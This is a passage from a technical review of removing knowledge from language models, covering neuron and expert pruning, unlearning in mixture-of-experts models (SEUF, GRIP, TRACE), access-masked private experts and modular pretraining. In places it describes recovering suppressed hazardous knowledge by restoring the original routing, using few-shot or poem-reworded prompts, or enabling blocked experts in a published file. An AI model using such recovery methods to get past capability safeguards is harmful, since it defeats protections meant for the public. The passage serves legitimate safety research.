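The idea of using narrow systems for safety is older than current language models. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposed that developers use advanced AI to produce the most compact system that can still learn, with as little knowledge in it as possible. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be specified. Developers would then teach each copy of this system only what it needed for one specialised job, such as proving theorems or designing computers, and control all the information it received. In Drexler's plan, unwanted knowledge never enters the specialist, so nobody has to find and remove it. This makes the specialist more like a model trained on filtered data than a pruned one. Drexler also warned that people could combine several safe specialists into a risky system.

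Pruning a language model in order to make it forget came later. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, ranked neurons in several dense models by comparing their activity on two kinds of text:

score = average activity on the text to be forgotten ÷ average activity on the text to be kept

They added a tiny number to the score's denominator to avoid dividing by zero, then deleted the neurons with the highest scores. They removed 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each round, because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for deleted neurons.

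Coding served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, cutting accuracy at predicting code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by about 20%. With the loss on general text limited to 5%, accuracy on code could be cut by about 35%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code in general was from ordinary text, while an image model's ability to recognise birds separated well from its ability to recognise everything else.

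The score is a ratio that is high for neurons much more active on code than on general text, and these neurons are removed first. A neuron equally active on both scores about 1 and is not removed until late in the process. This limits the damage to performance on general text, but it also leaves in place whatever the two kinds of text have in common. Jha's contrastive rule used the same kind of ratio to choose which experts to keep.

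### Are experts cleaner units than neurons?

Neurons make poor units for cutting partly because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. It stores them as overlapping patterns of activity, called superposition. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it "polysemantic", and deleting it damages all of them. An MoE layer might have less of this overlap, because each expert processes only some of the tokens, and concepts in different experts don't interfere with one another.

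Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy models that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. In the dense model, all the features shared the same 20 numbers. The other models had the same total size but divided the 20 numbers among four, ten or 20 experts. Models with more experts packed fewer features into each number. The dense model reconstructed the features more accurately, but the difference shrank as the number of experts grew.

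Some designs use very large numbers of very narrow experts. Chaudhari and colleagues mention Monet, a 2025 model by Park and others that raises the number of experts to roughly the size of a vocabulary, so that people can edit its capabilities by controlling which experts are active. With experts this narrow, an editor could in principle switch off one subject with less damage to related ones. But any knowledge of that subject held elsewhere in the network would remain.

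In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with the feed-forward networks of dense models. They used 12 full-size models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of LaTeX, programming code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers to detect it from the activity of one to 64 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron tracks it cleanly.

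In MoE models, a classifier that used one neuron was often nearly as good as one that used 64, while classifiers for dense models usually needed more than one. Total size doesn't explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token, did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses all seven billion. Single neurons also worked better in MoE models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. Qwen3-30B, which uses about 6%, did better than Mixtral, which uses 25%.

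The comparison somewhat favours MoE models. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and reported the best one for each concept. They used only tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the classifier started from text the router had already sorted, as they acknowledge. More importantly for pruning, finding one clean neuron for a concept doesn't show that it is the only one. The result would look the same if ten other experts contained equally good neurons.

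Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to describe what hundreds of experts do, and a second one to check the descriptions on new text. In their account, an expert might handle a narrow task such as closing brackets in LaTeX. They conclude that experts do not specialise in broad subjects, such as biology, or simply process particular words. If this is true in general, a model is unlikely to have an expert just for knowledge of pathogens. Answering a question about a virus would use many small operations, such as reading abbreviations or following a sequence of steps, that many harmless subjects also need.

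### Which neurons a subject uses

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked inside the experts of six MoE models. They scored each neuron on text from one subject at a time:

importance = √(Σ (p · a)²) · ‖w‖, summed over all tokens of the text

Here p is the gate weight of the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activity and w is the set of weights through which the neuron affects the output. The formula resembles the scores for pruning whole experts, but it gives each neuron within an expert a separate score. The text came from nine collections. One was code, and the other eight were a set of written answers and a set of multiple-choice questions for each of general chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese.

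In each layer, the researchers picked the most important 6.25% of neurons for each collection of text. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Two different collections shared only 15–24%, still well above the 6.25% expected by chance. The difference between subjects doesn't come only from vocabulary, because much of it remained when the researchers counted only a few very common tokens that appeared in every sample. The models use different neurons for the same word in a medical text and in a program.

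Subjects do therefore leave a clear mark on a model, but they also share many neurons. On average, only 28–40% of a collection's top neurons were absent from the top groups of all eight others. Zhou and colleagues call these neurons exclusive, but a neuron still counts as exclusive if it ranks just below the cut-off for another collection, or if it is vital for a subject outside the nine, such as law or cookery. The exclusive share rose to 47–64% when the researchers picked only the top 1%, and fell to 19–25% when they picked the top 12.5%.

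Whole experts were even less separate. Zhou and colleagues identified the experts that held a disproportionate number of a collection's exclusive neurons. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model from which Jha made the coding specialist, these averaged about 34 of the 256 experts in a layer. They were specialised, holding 83% of the exclusive neurons, but they handled only 32% of the routing for their own collection and 11% of the routing for the others. Deleting them would leave about two thirds of the collection's usual expert processing in place and would also damage performance on the other collections.

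The researchers also tested whether models need these neurons. They deleted the top 10% for one collection at a time and ran tests on that collection's subject. As a control, they deleted a random 10%. The table gives scores in per cent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tests are HumanEval for code, GSM8K for school mathematics, PubMedQA for medicine and C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese.

| Test | Original | Random 10% deleted | Top 10% for written answers deleted | Top 10% for multiple-choice questions deleted |
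|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.3 | 95.7 | 0.0 | not tested |
| Mathematics | 96.7 | 95.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Medicine | 76.4 | 76.4 | 63.4 | 38.4 |
| Chinese exam | 83.6 | 83.2 | 76.4 | 40.0 |

The losses in code and mathematics were almost total, with similar results in the other five models. The model clearly can't do these tasks without those neurons. But each group includes neurons that are also important for other subjects, and the researchers tested only the matching subject. A model that scores zero on code after such a deletion may therefore have lost much of its ability to write anything. The researchers also did not fine-tune the damaged models, so we can't tell from the zeros how easily the skills would return.

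On the Chinese exam, deleting the neurons most important for Chinese prose lowered the score by only seven points, while deleting those most important for Chinese multiple-choice questions cut it by more than half. Across all six models, the top neurons for written answers and for multiple-choice questions on the same subject overlapped by only about 35% on average. Someone who used multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP to find the neurons for hazardous biology might therefore delete much of what the model needs to answer such questions but less of what it needs to write about biology. The WMDP score would then overstate the loss.

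One of the medical results shows that a single score can mislead. In an older model, Qwen1.5-MoE, deleting neurons important for medicine raised the PubMedQA score from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The original model answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. The pruned versions gave other answers, which were more often right, but they still scored below the 55.2% that a model would get by always answering "yes".

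### Pruning inside experts

Zhou and colleagues used the same scores to make models smaller. Their method, RAMPr, removes neurons within each expert rather than whole experts. One version adds up a neuron's importance over all subjects. The other converts the neuron's importance for each subject into a share of that subject's total and uses the highest share, so a neuron vital to only one subject can still be kept. The researchers left the router and the shared experts unchanged.

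Removing individual neurons sometimes preserved performance better than deleting whole experts. When 75% of the neurons in GLM-4.7-Flash were kept, the second version of RAMPr averaged 71.9% on 11 tests. A model that REAP had pruned by the same amount averaged 69.0%, and the original averaged 74.7%. But REAP did better when only half of Qwen3-30B was kept, averaging 60.8% compared with 52.7% and 40.2% for the two versions of RAMPr.

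As with expert pruning, the outcome depended heavily on calibration data. The half-size Qwen3-30B solved 4% of the programming problems in MBPP when calibrated with data from 11 subjects and formats, and 66.8% when calibrated with data from only the five collections of written answers. Both versions had the same number of neurons deleted.

RAMPr is meant to preserve every subject, and nobody has yet used it to remove one. Deleting all of a subject's important neurons would damage other subjects, because 60–72% of those neurons are shared, and sparing the shared ones would leave most of the important neurons in place. Deleting smaller units reduces this conflict, but it remains even with single neurons, the smallest units these methods delete.

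### Three experts that everything depends on

Deleting an expert can also cause a dramatic loss even if that expert has little to do with any subject. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a few experts, which they call super experts, produce extremely large outputs early in the network. Qwen3-30B has three among its 6,144 experts, one in each of three early layers. Their largest outputs reached 744, 540 and 430, compared with 63.5 for the next expert.

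| Experts deleted from Qwen3-30B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | School mathematics | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.70 | 89.6% | 77.8% |
| Three super experts | 59.86 | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Random experts, average of five runs | 8.71 | 89.8% | 77.8% |

Deleting the three super experts made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text, while random deletions had almost no effect. The damage was worse in DeepSeek-R1, which solved 79.3% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems before losing ten of its 15,677 experts and none afterwards. Its score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to zero. Its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, so this is another case in which a model still predicts text fairly well but can no longer complete a task.

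The super experts' large outputs create extreme values in the vectors that pass between layers. Later layers use these values to form attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. Without the super experts, the sinks collapse and attention is distributed badly throughout the network. Su and colleagues found the same super experts using web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code, and fine-tuning the models to follow instructions did not change which experts they were.

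The ten experts in DeepSeek-R1 support a mechanism that all subjects use, although someone who saw only the mathematics scores could conclude that they store the model's mathematics. Most of the mathematical knowledge is probably still in the rest of the model, which can no longer use it properly.

### Specialisation and exclusivity

An expert specialises in a subject if it is more active, or contributes more, on text about that subject than on other text. The subject is exclusive to that expert if no other part of the model supports it. Routing counts and activity scores measure specialisation, but pruning an expert removes the model's ability in a subject only if the subject is exclusive to that expert. An expert can be highly specialised in a subject that many other parts of the model also support.

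A skill may depend on an expert that contains only part of it. Suppose a model answers a question about a virus in two steps. Expert A recognises the virus's name, and expert B supplies the facts about how it spreads. Deleting A would reduce the model to guessing even though the facts are still in B, so A would look like the place where they are stored. Fine-tuning would only have to restore the recognition of names. If A and a third expert both recognised the name, deleting A might change nothing, even though the model had been using A to recognise it.

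It would also be a mistake to conclude that an expert holds no knowledge of a subject because it was inactive on that subject in one set of tests. An expert may be inactive in every available sample and still hold knowledge that fine-tuning, or a different choice of experts per token, would bring into use.

Removal can succeed even if a skill doesn't sit entirely in the deleted part. A model with no training in virology would still know grammar, arithmetic and the general biology found in other texts, which would help it learn virology. The deleted part therefore only has to contain what such a model would lack. Measuring routing or activity can't show whether it does, so a relearning test is still necessary.

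Ordinary training does little to confine a subject to one part of a network. Even in networks far smaller than any language model, Michaud and colleagues needed 10,000 steps of special training to separate two unrelated skills. Developers who want the option of deleting a subject later may do better to force it into chosen modules while the model is learning it.

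## When the router changes and the experts stay

With unlearning, a developer doesn't have to find the right experts to delete. The developer trains the whole model to do badly on an unwanted subject, and the training determines which weights change. In an MoE model, much of the effect can come from changes in routing. The router then stops selecting the experts that hold the knowledge, but their weights stay in the file. A provider can also block experts on purpose, so that only some users benefit from them.

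### How unlearning can succeed on paper

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted subject. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, the forget loss is the ordinary prediction loss on text about that subject with the sign reversed. The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on other text, weighted by λ. Neither loss depends on where the knowledge is stored or whether it still exists.

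Suppose a layer uses one expert per token. For a token in a text about viruses, the router scores expert A at 2.0 and expert B at 1.8. Only A holds facts that help predict the next word. Training could make the prediction worse by overwriting those facts, which may involve changing many weights. It could also lower A's score by slightly more than 0.2, so that the router picks B. Either change improves the forget loss, but the second is much smaller.

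Once the router sends text about viruses to B instead of A, further unlearning is unlikely to erase the facts in A, because training on a token changes only the experts that process it. The unlearning changes B instead, although B may have little to do with viruses and may be useful for ordinary subjects. The model's score on the unwanted subject falls and its general ability suffers, but the facts remain in A.

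Unlearning can change which experts are selected even when the routers are frozen. The router in each layer selects experts based on the vector it receives from the previous layer. If unlearning changes experts in the early layers, later routers receive different vectors and may select different experts.

### Unlearning a single expert

Zhuang and colleagues observed this outcome, which they called "fake unlearning", in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a model with 64 routed experts per layer. The router sent most tokens in hazardous text to between six and nine of these experts. During gradient ascent, it selected steadily fewer of the experts it had originally used for this text, while the forget loss kept improving.

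The researchers also varied which weights gradient ascent could change. The table gives scores on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU.

| Weights trained | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 41.9% | 59.8% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Routers and experts | 29.5% | 33.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |
| Routers only | 25.3% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 33.2% |
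| Experts only | 25.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% | 34.4% |

The models with only their routers retrained scored close to guessing on WMDP, although every expert kept its original weights. Anyone with a copy of the old router could restore the original model without any training. But the retrained models had also lost most of their general ability, so the damage went well beyond the target subject. Three other unlearning methods, including RMU, did similar damage. Two dense models, which have no router, mostly lost more of the target knowledge and less of their general ability.

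The remedy that Zhuang and colleagues propose, SEUF, confines unlearning to one expert. It first runs a sample of the unwanted text through the model and finds the expert with the highest average gate weight. It then trains only that expert and its router, about 0.06% of the model's parameters, and adds a penalty called an anchor loss:

anchor loss = Σ (gᵢ − aᵢ)², summed over all experts i in the layer

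Here gᵢ is the gate weight of expert i, and aᵢ is 1 for the chosen expert and 0 for the others. Suppose A is the chosen expert and the gate weights of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The penalty is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the weights drifted to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the penalty would rise to 0.81 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 1.26. The anchor therefore keeps the router sending the unwanted text to A, where unlearning can act on it.

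SEUF prevented much of the damage. On Qwen1.5-MoE, adding it to gradient ascent raised the MMLU score from 33.9% to 50.1%, with nearly the same WMDP score. Adding it to RMU raised the MMLU score from 35.6% to 53.5%. Unlearning more experts lowered MMLU scores. At a WMDP score of about 25%, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 51.0% on MMLU with one expert unlearned, 46.5% with six in the same layer and 25.7% with six in different layers.

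SEUF probably does not erase the knowledge. It leaves 99.94% of the parameters unchanged, including nearly all of the experts that processed the hazardous text. One altered expert may disturb the vectors that later layers rely on to use their stored knowledge. A control experiment with RMU fits this explanation. Unlearning a randomly chosen expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered the WMDP score to 27.2%, slightly below the 28.6% reached with the selected expert. The choice mattered in Qwen1.5-MoE, where the score was 35.1% with the random expert and 25.4% with the selected one.

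Zhuang and colleagues used computer-optimised prompts to try to draw out facts that one of their models had unlearned, taken from another benchmark, RWKU. The score stayed at 1%. However, the attack did not change the model's weights, and the main experiments don't include a relearning test, so they don't measure how quickly fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

### Measuring the change in routing

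Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, went a step further by restoring the original routing to see what came back. They first needed a measure of how much the routing had changed, which they call routing stability:

routing stability = number of experts selected both before and after ÷ number selected before, after or both

They average this over all test inputs and layers. Suppose the router selects experts 1 to 8 for a token before unlearning, and experts 1 to 5, 9, 10 and 11 afterwards. Five experts appear in both sets and 11 appear in at least one, so the stability is 5/11, or about 0.45. The value ranges from 0, when the sets share no experts, to 1, when the selection hasn't changed.

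The researchers measured stability on ordinary text that the model was supposed to keep handling well, so a low value is a sign of collateral damage. The stability of Qwen3-30B was 0.21 after unlearning with gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss) and 0.43 after unlearning with RMU. A stability of 0.21 corresponds to keeping fewer than three of the eight experts for a typical token.

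When unlearning changes the router's weights, GRIP removes any part of the change that would alter an expert's score on the ordinary text that already uses it. On other ordinary text, the score may change as long as it stays too low for the router to select the expert. For example, suppose the token vectors have only two entries, and the second is zero for all the ordinary text that uses expert A. If A's row of router weights is (2, 1), the vector (1, 0) gets a score of 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2. Changing the row to (2, −2) leaves this score at 2, but lowers the score of a token about viruses with the vector (1, 1) from 3 to 0.

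As the example shows, this rule protects the routing of ordinary text but doesn't by itself stop the router from steering virus text away from A. Zhu and colleagues argue that it limits such steering in practice, because the same router rows serve both kinds of text. They also offer a faster version that runs unlearning without the rule, then adjusts the router once to bring its scores on ordinary text as close as possible to their original values. This adds 21% to the training time, compared with 71% for the version that applies the rule during training.

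To test for hidden knowledge, the researchers ran the unlearned model on forgotten questions for which the routing had changed, but forced it to use the experts the original router would have selected. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B, with RMU as the unlearning method and WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the target. The original model scores about 70% on MMLU.

| Method | WMDP | MMLU | Routing stability | WMDP with original routing |
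|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 26% | 35% | 0.43 | 37% |
| RMU with router weights frozen | 26% | 32% | 0.57 | not reported |
| RMU with SEUF | 25% | 58% | 0.89 | 33% |
| RMU with GRIP during training | 24% | 65% | 0.96 | 27% |
| RMU with GRIP's later adjustment | 28% | 66% | 0.99 | not reported |

All five models perform equally badly on cybersecurity in ordinary use, but restoring the routing reveals differences between them. RMU on its own gained 11 percentage points, SEUF gained eight and GRIP gained three, which the researchers consider within the noise. Some of the knowledge was therefore still in the experts, but the routing no longer reached it. The frozen router's stability of 0.57 also confirms that routing drifts even when the router itself is unchanged.

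The gains are modest. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 37% means that it knows about 16% of them. Zhu and colleagues call the 11-point gain a "recovery rate", but it isn't a share of what the model had lost. That share can't be calculated from their comparison, which doesn't include the original model's WMDP score. An earlier version of their paper gave a recovery figure of 61% for unconstrained unlearning, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

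The test probably misses some surviving knowledge, because unlearning also changed the experts and the vectors that reach them. Sending a token back to expert A doesn't help much if A now receives an unfamiliar input. Fine-tuning could correct this mismatch, but the researchers didn't run a relearning test.

The GRIP paper nevertheless concludes that the method forces "genuine parameter-level erasure", which its evidence doesn't establish. Deeb and Roger used fine-tuning to recover most of what RMU had suppressed in dense models, which have no router, and so did Doshi and Stickland. GRIP prevents a form of suppression specific to MoE models, but a model can still suppress knowledge in the ways that dense models do.

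Zhu and colleagues found that GRIP also helped against two prompt attacks, which ordinary users could carry out without access to the weights. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised the score of the model without GRIP from 26% to 38%, and rewording the questions as poems raised it to 37%. With GRIP, the scores were 28% and 29%. After ordinary unlearning, users of a hosted MoE model may therefore be able to recover some of the targeted knowledge by phrasing a question differently.

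### Mismatched training signals

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, offer another explanation for the loss of general ability. Unlearning relies on the retain loss to protect what the model should keep. But ordinary text protects an expert only if the router sends it there, and the experts busiest with hazardous text may see very little of it. For gradient difference, they write the training signal that one expert receives as

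signal = −p_f · G_f + λ · p_r · G_r

Here p_f is the share of unwanted tokens that the router sends to the expert, and G_f is the average gradient from those tokens. p_r and G_r are the same quantities for ordinary text. Suppose expert A receives 30% of the unwanted tokens and 2% of the ordinary ones. If the average gradients are equally large and λ is 1, the pressure to forget is 15 times as strong as the pressure to retain. Raising λ to 15 would balance the two for A. But no single value of λ suits both A and an expert that receives 10% of both kinds of text. With λ at 15, the second expert's pressure to retain would be 15 times as strong as its pressure to forget, and it would forget very little.

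Their method, TRACE, picks out the experts that receive an unusually large share of the unwanted tokens and trains only those. It also gives extra weight to the ordinary tokens routed to those experts. If 2% of ordinary tokens reach expert A, for example, counting each of those tokens several times protects A more strongly without changing λ for the whole model. The WMDP scores below are averages of the biology and cybersecurity questions.

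| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE, WMDP | Qwen1.5-MoE, MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, WMDP | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| TRACE, selection of experts only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE, complete | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

TRACE preserved nearly all of the models' general ability. Most of the improvement came from restricting training to selected experts, and the extra weight on ordinary tokens added only one or two points. A separate comparison supports the explanation more directly. When the text to retain was changed from Wikipedia to harmless material about biology and cybersecurity, whose routes through the model are closer to those of the hazardous text, plain gradient difference did about as well as TRACE.

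In another experiment, Xie and colleagues made Qwen3-30B unlearn the Harry Potter books while retaining text from a fan encyclopedia. Here the extra weight made the score for retained knowledge much higher, raising it from 55.2 to 66.0, above the original model's 62.5. They explain that the model was learning new facts from the encyclopedia, so part of the apparent protection was ordinary training.

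These experiments show how to unlearn with less damage, but they provide little evidence about where the unwanted knowledge went. The main experiments don't include a relearning test or a run with the original routing. TRACE also leaves the attention weights and every expert it doesn't select unchanged, so any hazardous facts stored there are still in the model.

### Blocking experts on purpose

A provider that only wants to control who can use a capability doesn't need to erase it. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) add new experts to a finished model and make them available only to authorised users. They froze all the weights of their main test model, Qwen3-30B, added 16 private experts to each of the last two layers, and trained these experts on about 16 million tokens of examples of a model calling external tools.

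When a request arrives, the provider's system attaches a yes-or-no authorisation to it. In the two altered layers, an authorised request can use only the private experts, and any other request can use only the original ones. The software enforces this by masking the blocked experts before the router selects. The authorisation comes from the provider's own records, so claiming to be an administrator in a prompt does not give a user access to the private experts. If the authorisation is missing or malformed, the system treats the request as unauthorised.

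Huang and Singh make three claims and test each one separately, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

**Blocked experts do not run.** The researchers wrote 64 scenarios that tried to get around the block, for instance with false claims of authority, damaged authorisation data, or batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. Across these scenarios, the system should have denied access 96 times, and no private expert ran in any of those cases. Separate monitoring code attached to the private experts matched the router's records. Because the mask makes it impossible for the router to select a blocked expert, the test mainly checks for software bugs.

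One such mistake would be to reuse stored results from an authorised request in an unauthorised one. A language model saves time by storing intermediate results for text it has already processed. Reusing them this way would give the unauthorised request the benefit of the private experts without running them. The system therefore labels these stores and does not share them between the two kinds of request.

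Training changed only the private experts. All 32 of them changed, while a digital fingerprint of the original weights was identical before and after training in all three runs.

The claim that the private experts improve a stated task had mixed support. On 75 problems from ToolFailBench, a test of tool use, the share of correct answers rose from 50.7% to 72.0%. It rose from 56% to 61% on 100 problems similar to the training data, and fell from 15.0% to 14.4% on 160 problems with more complicated constraints. Blocking access to the private experts can work perfectly even when those experts add little capability.

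The researchers also tried a more conventional design, a LoRA add-on of the same size with a switch meant to turn it off for unauthorised requests. It was about as useful on ToolFailBench, but parts of it still ran 1,225 times when access should have been denied, compared with about 2.9 million times when access was allowed. This result shows why a provider should check what actually ran, though it doesn't show that every such switch fails.

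Huang and Singh write, "We make no claim of knowledge removal." The attention weights and the original experts may already support similar behaviour, and in their tests they did, since the model still solved half of the ToolFailBench problems without the private experts. Blocking access to the private experts takes away only what the additional training contributed. If the original model already had knowledge of pathogens, the block would leave that knowledge available to everyone.

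For a hosted model, a block can still be enough. Huang and Singh assume that an attacker can send any text but can't change the weights, the software or the server. Under that assumption, an expert that never runs can't contribute to an answer, even if its weights still contain the relevant knowledge. The block is also reversible, since the model gave exactly the same answers as the first time when the researchers allowed access, denied it and allowed it again. The provider still has to guard against stolen credentials and against authorised users who pass answers on. The researchers did not examine whether response times or memory use could reveal anything.

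Publishing the complete file would immediately end the protection, because anyone running the model could set the authorisation to yes for every request. By the cost definition, the capability was only suppressed.

The developer could instead publish the model without its private experts. Because the additional training changed only those experts, the published model would be identical to the original Qwen3-30B. Relearning what the private experts contributed would take exactly as much training as learning it for the first time, so deleting them counts as complete removal. Deleting them can't remove anything that Qwen3-30B learned in pretraining, because that knowledge is in the weights that everyone receives. To make it removable, a developer would have to keep it in separate modules during pretraining, as Roland and colleagues do for their own form of access control.

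## DEMix, EMO and GRAM, models pretrained with removable modules

A developer who may want to delete a subject later can control which weights learn from which texts throughout pretraining. DEMix (2021) does this by giving each source of text its own expert. EMO makes all the tokens of a document choose from the same pool of experts and lets subject groupings form on their own. GRAM adds small modules to an ordinary network and trains each one on a single sensitive subject. In relearning tests, GRAM resisted recovering deleted subjects about as well as models trained on filtered data. DEMix has been through one such test, but the version tested had learned too little for the result to mean much. The EMO paper reports none.

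### An expert for every source of text

In *DEMix Layers* (2021), Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues sorted their training text by source into eight domains, including medical papers, US court opinions and Reddit comments. They replaced every feed-forward network in a transformer with eight experts, one per domain. During training, a document's domain label determines which expert processes it, so a DEMix layer needs no learned router. The medical expert therefore learns only from medical papers, while the attention weights and embedding table learn from all eight domains.

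When the model processes text without a label after training, it blends the experts, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text well so far. Suppose the medical and news experts start out equally likely, and the medical expert gave the preceding words four times the probability that the news expert did. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If an engineer removes an expert, this procedure divides its texts among the remaining experts.

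Gururangan and colleagues tested the effect of removing experts from a small model with about 512 million parameters. For each domain, they measured perplexity with all the experts and then without that domain's expert. They also trained a model from scratch without that domain's text.

| Domain | All experts | Domain's expert removed | Never trained on the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
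| Computer science papers | 15.7 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Reddit comments | 34.4 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Average | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

The last column gives the perplexity of a model never trained on the domain. Without that comparison, the rise from 18.2 to 28.5 when the expert is removed could mean that the model lost most of its knowledge of the domain or only a little. Perplexity can't rise without limit, because even a model that has never seen a medical paper can predict much of one from English grammar and common words. Converted to loss, removing the expert raised the average by about 0.45, and never training on the domain raised it by about 0.52. Removal therefore produced about 86% of the full effect.

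For web pages and news articles, the model did even worse without the expert than the model that had never seen the domain. Gururangan and colleagues take this as a sign that most learning about a domain happens in its expert. The comparison may also have slightly favoured the third model, because they trained it on out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg in place of the missing domain. It therefore still had eight experts, while the other model had seven. The expert trained on books may have helped with web pages, since the web expert was the closest match for the books in a separate experiment.

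These perplexities measure behaviour before any further training. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert "offers no guarantee" that the model has fully forgotten its domain, because the attention weights and embeddings were trained on all domains. They report no relearning test. One would be needed because the bilingual model of Lee and colleagues relearned Korean quickly, even after imitating an English-only model almost perfectly.

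DEMix also divides its domains by the source of the text rather than its subject. Web pages, news articles and Reddit comments all discuss medicine, so the experts trained on them learn some of it. Deleting the medical expert would remove what the model learned only from medical papers, so a developer worried about pathogens would also need to sort the text in the other seven domains by subject.

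The design also lets an engineer add a new expert after pretraining and freeze the rest of the model. Deleting that expert restores the earlier model exactly, as with Huang and Singh's private experts.

### Groups of experts that form without labels

DEMix needs a domain label for every training document, and someone has to choose the domains in advance. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) avoids both requirements. EMO is a standard MoE model with a learned router and one shared expert, but its training adds a rule based on the assumption that tokens in the same document usually belong to the same subject.

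For each document, an EMO layer selects experts in three steps:

1. The router gives every token a set of probabilities, one for each routed expert.
2. The layer averages these probabilities over all tokens in the document. The d experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
3. Each token selects its top k experts from the pool. The layer sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

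In symbols, with pₜ(i) as the probability of expert i for token t, and P as the pool, the rescaled probability is

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ pₜ(j), summed over all experts j in P

for an expert in the pool, and zero for any other expert.

Suppose a document has two tokens, a layer has four experts, the pool size is two and each token uses one expert:

| Expert | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
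| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

A and B form the pool. The first token goes to A. The second would go to D in a standard MoE model, but here it has to go to B, whose rescaled probability is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Over many documents, this pushes the router to send related texts to the same group of experts.

The pool size d varies randomly between documents, from eight to all 127 routed experts. When Wang and colleagues trained with a fixed pool size, the model worked well with that number of experts but worse with others. They also had to change the usual penalty for uneven use of experts. It normally covers only a few documents at a time, which encourages the router to spread each document's tokens across many experts, so they calculated it over many more documents.

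EMO has 14 billion parameters, uses one billion per token, and was trained on about a trillion tokens. The complete model performed about as well as a standard MoE model with the same design and training data. It scored 42.8% on MMLU, compared with 42.4% for the standard model, and 12.0% on school mathematics, compared with 13.9%.

The difference between EMO and the standard model appeared when each kept only the experts most relevant to one subject. Averaged over 16 subject groups from MMLU, EMO lost about one percentage point with a quarter of its experts and about three with an eighth, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15. The full EMO model scores only about 18 points above guessing, so the three-point drop is roughly a sixth of its measurable ability.

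Wang and colleagues also took a standard MoE model and applied the pool rule only during a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. The table compares the two models on MMLU.

| Experts kept | Rule applied throughout | Rule applied only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The late rule gave weaker results, but developers may be able to make a finished model somewhat more modular.

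In EMO, one example question, presented with five worked ones, was enough to find a good subset of experts for an MMLU subject. Ranking experts by average routing probability worked about as well as EASY-EP, the more elaborate score that Dong and colleagues developed for DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens by the experts they were routed to, and found that the groups matched subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews in EMO, but categories such as prepositions and definite articles in the standard model.

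This makes EMO look like a good candidate for removing subjects, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. They evaluated and fine-tuned subsets only on the subjects those subsets were meant to keep. They did not, for example, test the mathematics subset on medicine, or fine-tune it on medical text to see how quickly medical knowledge returned.

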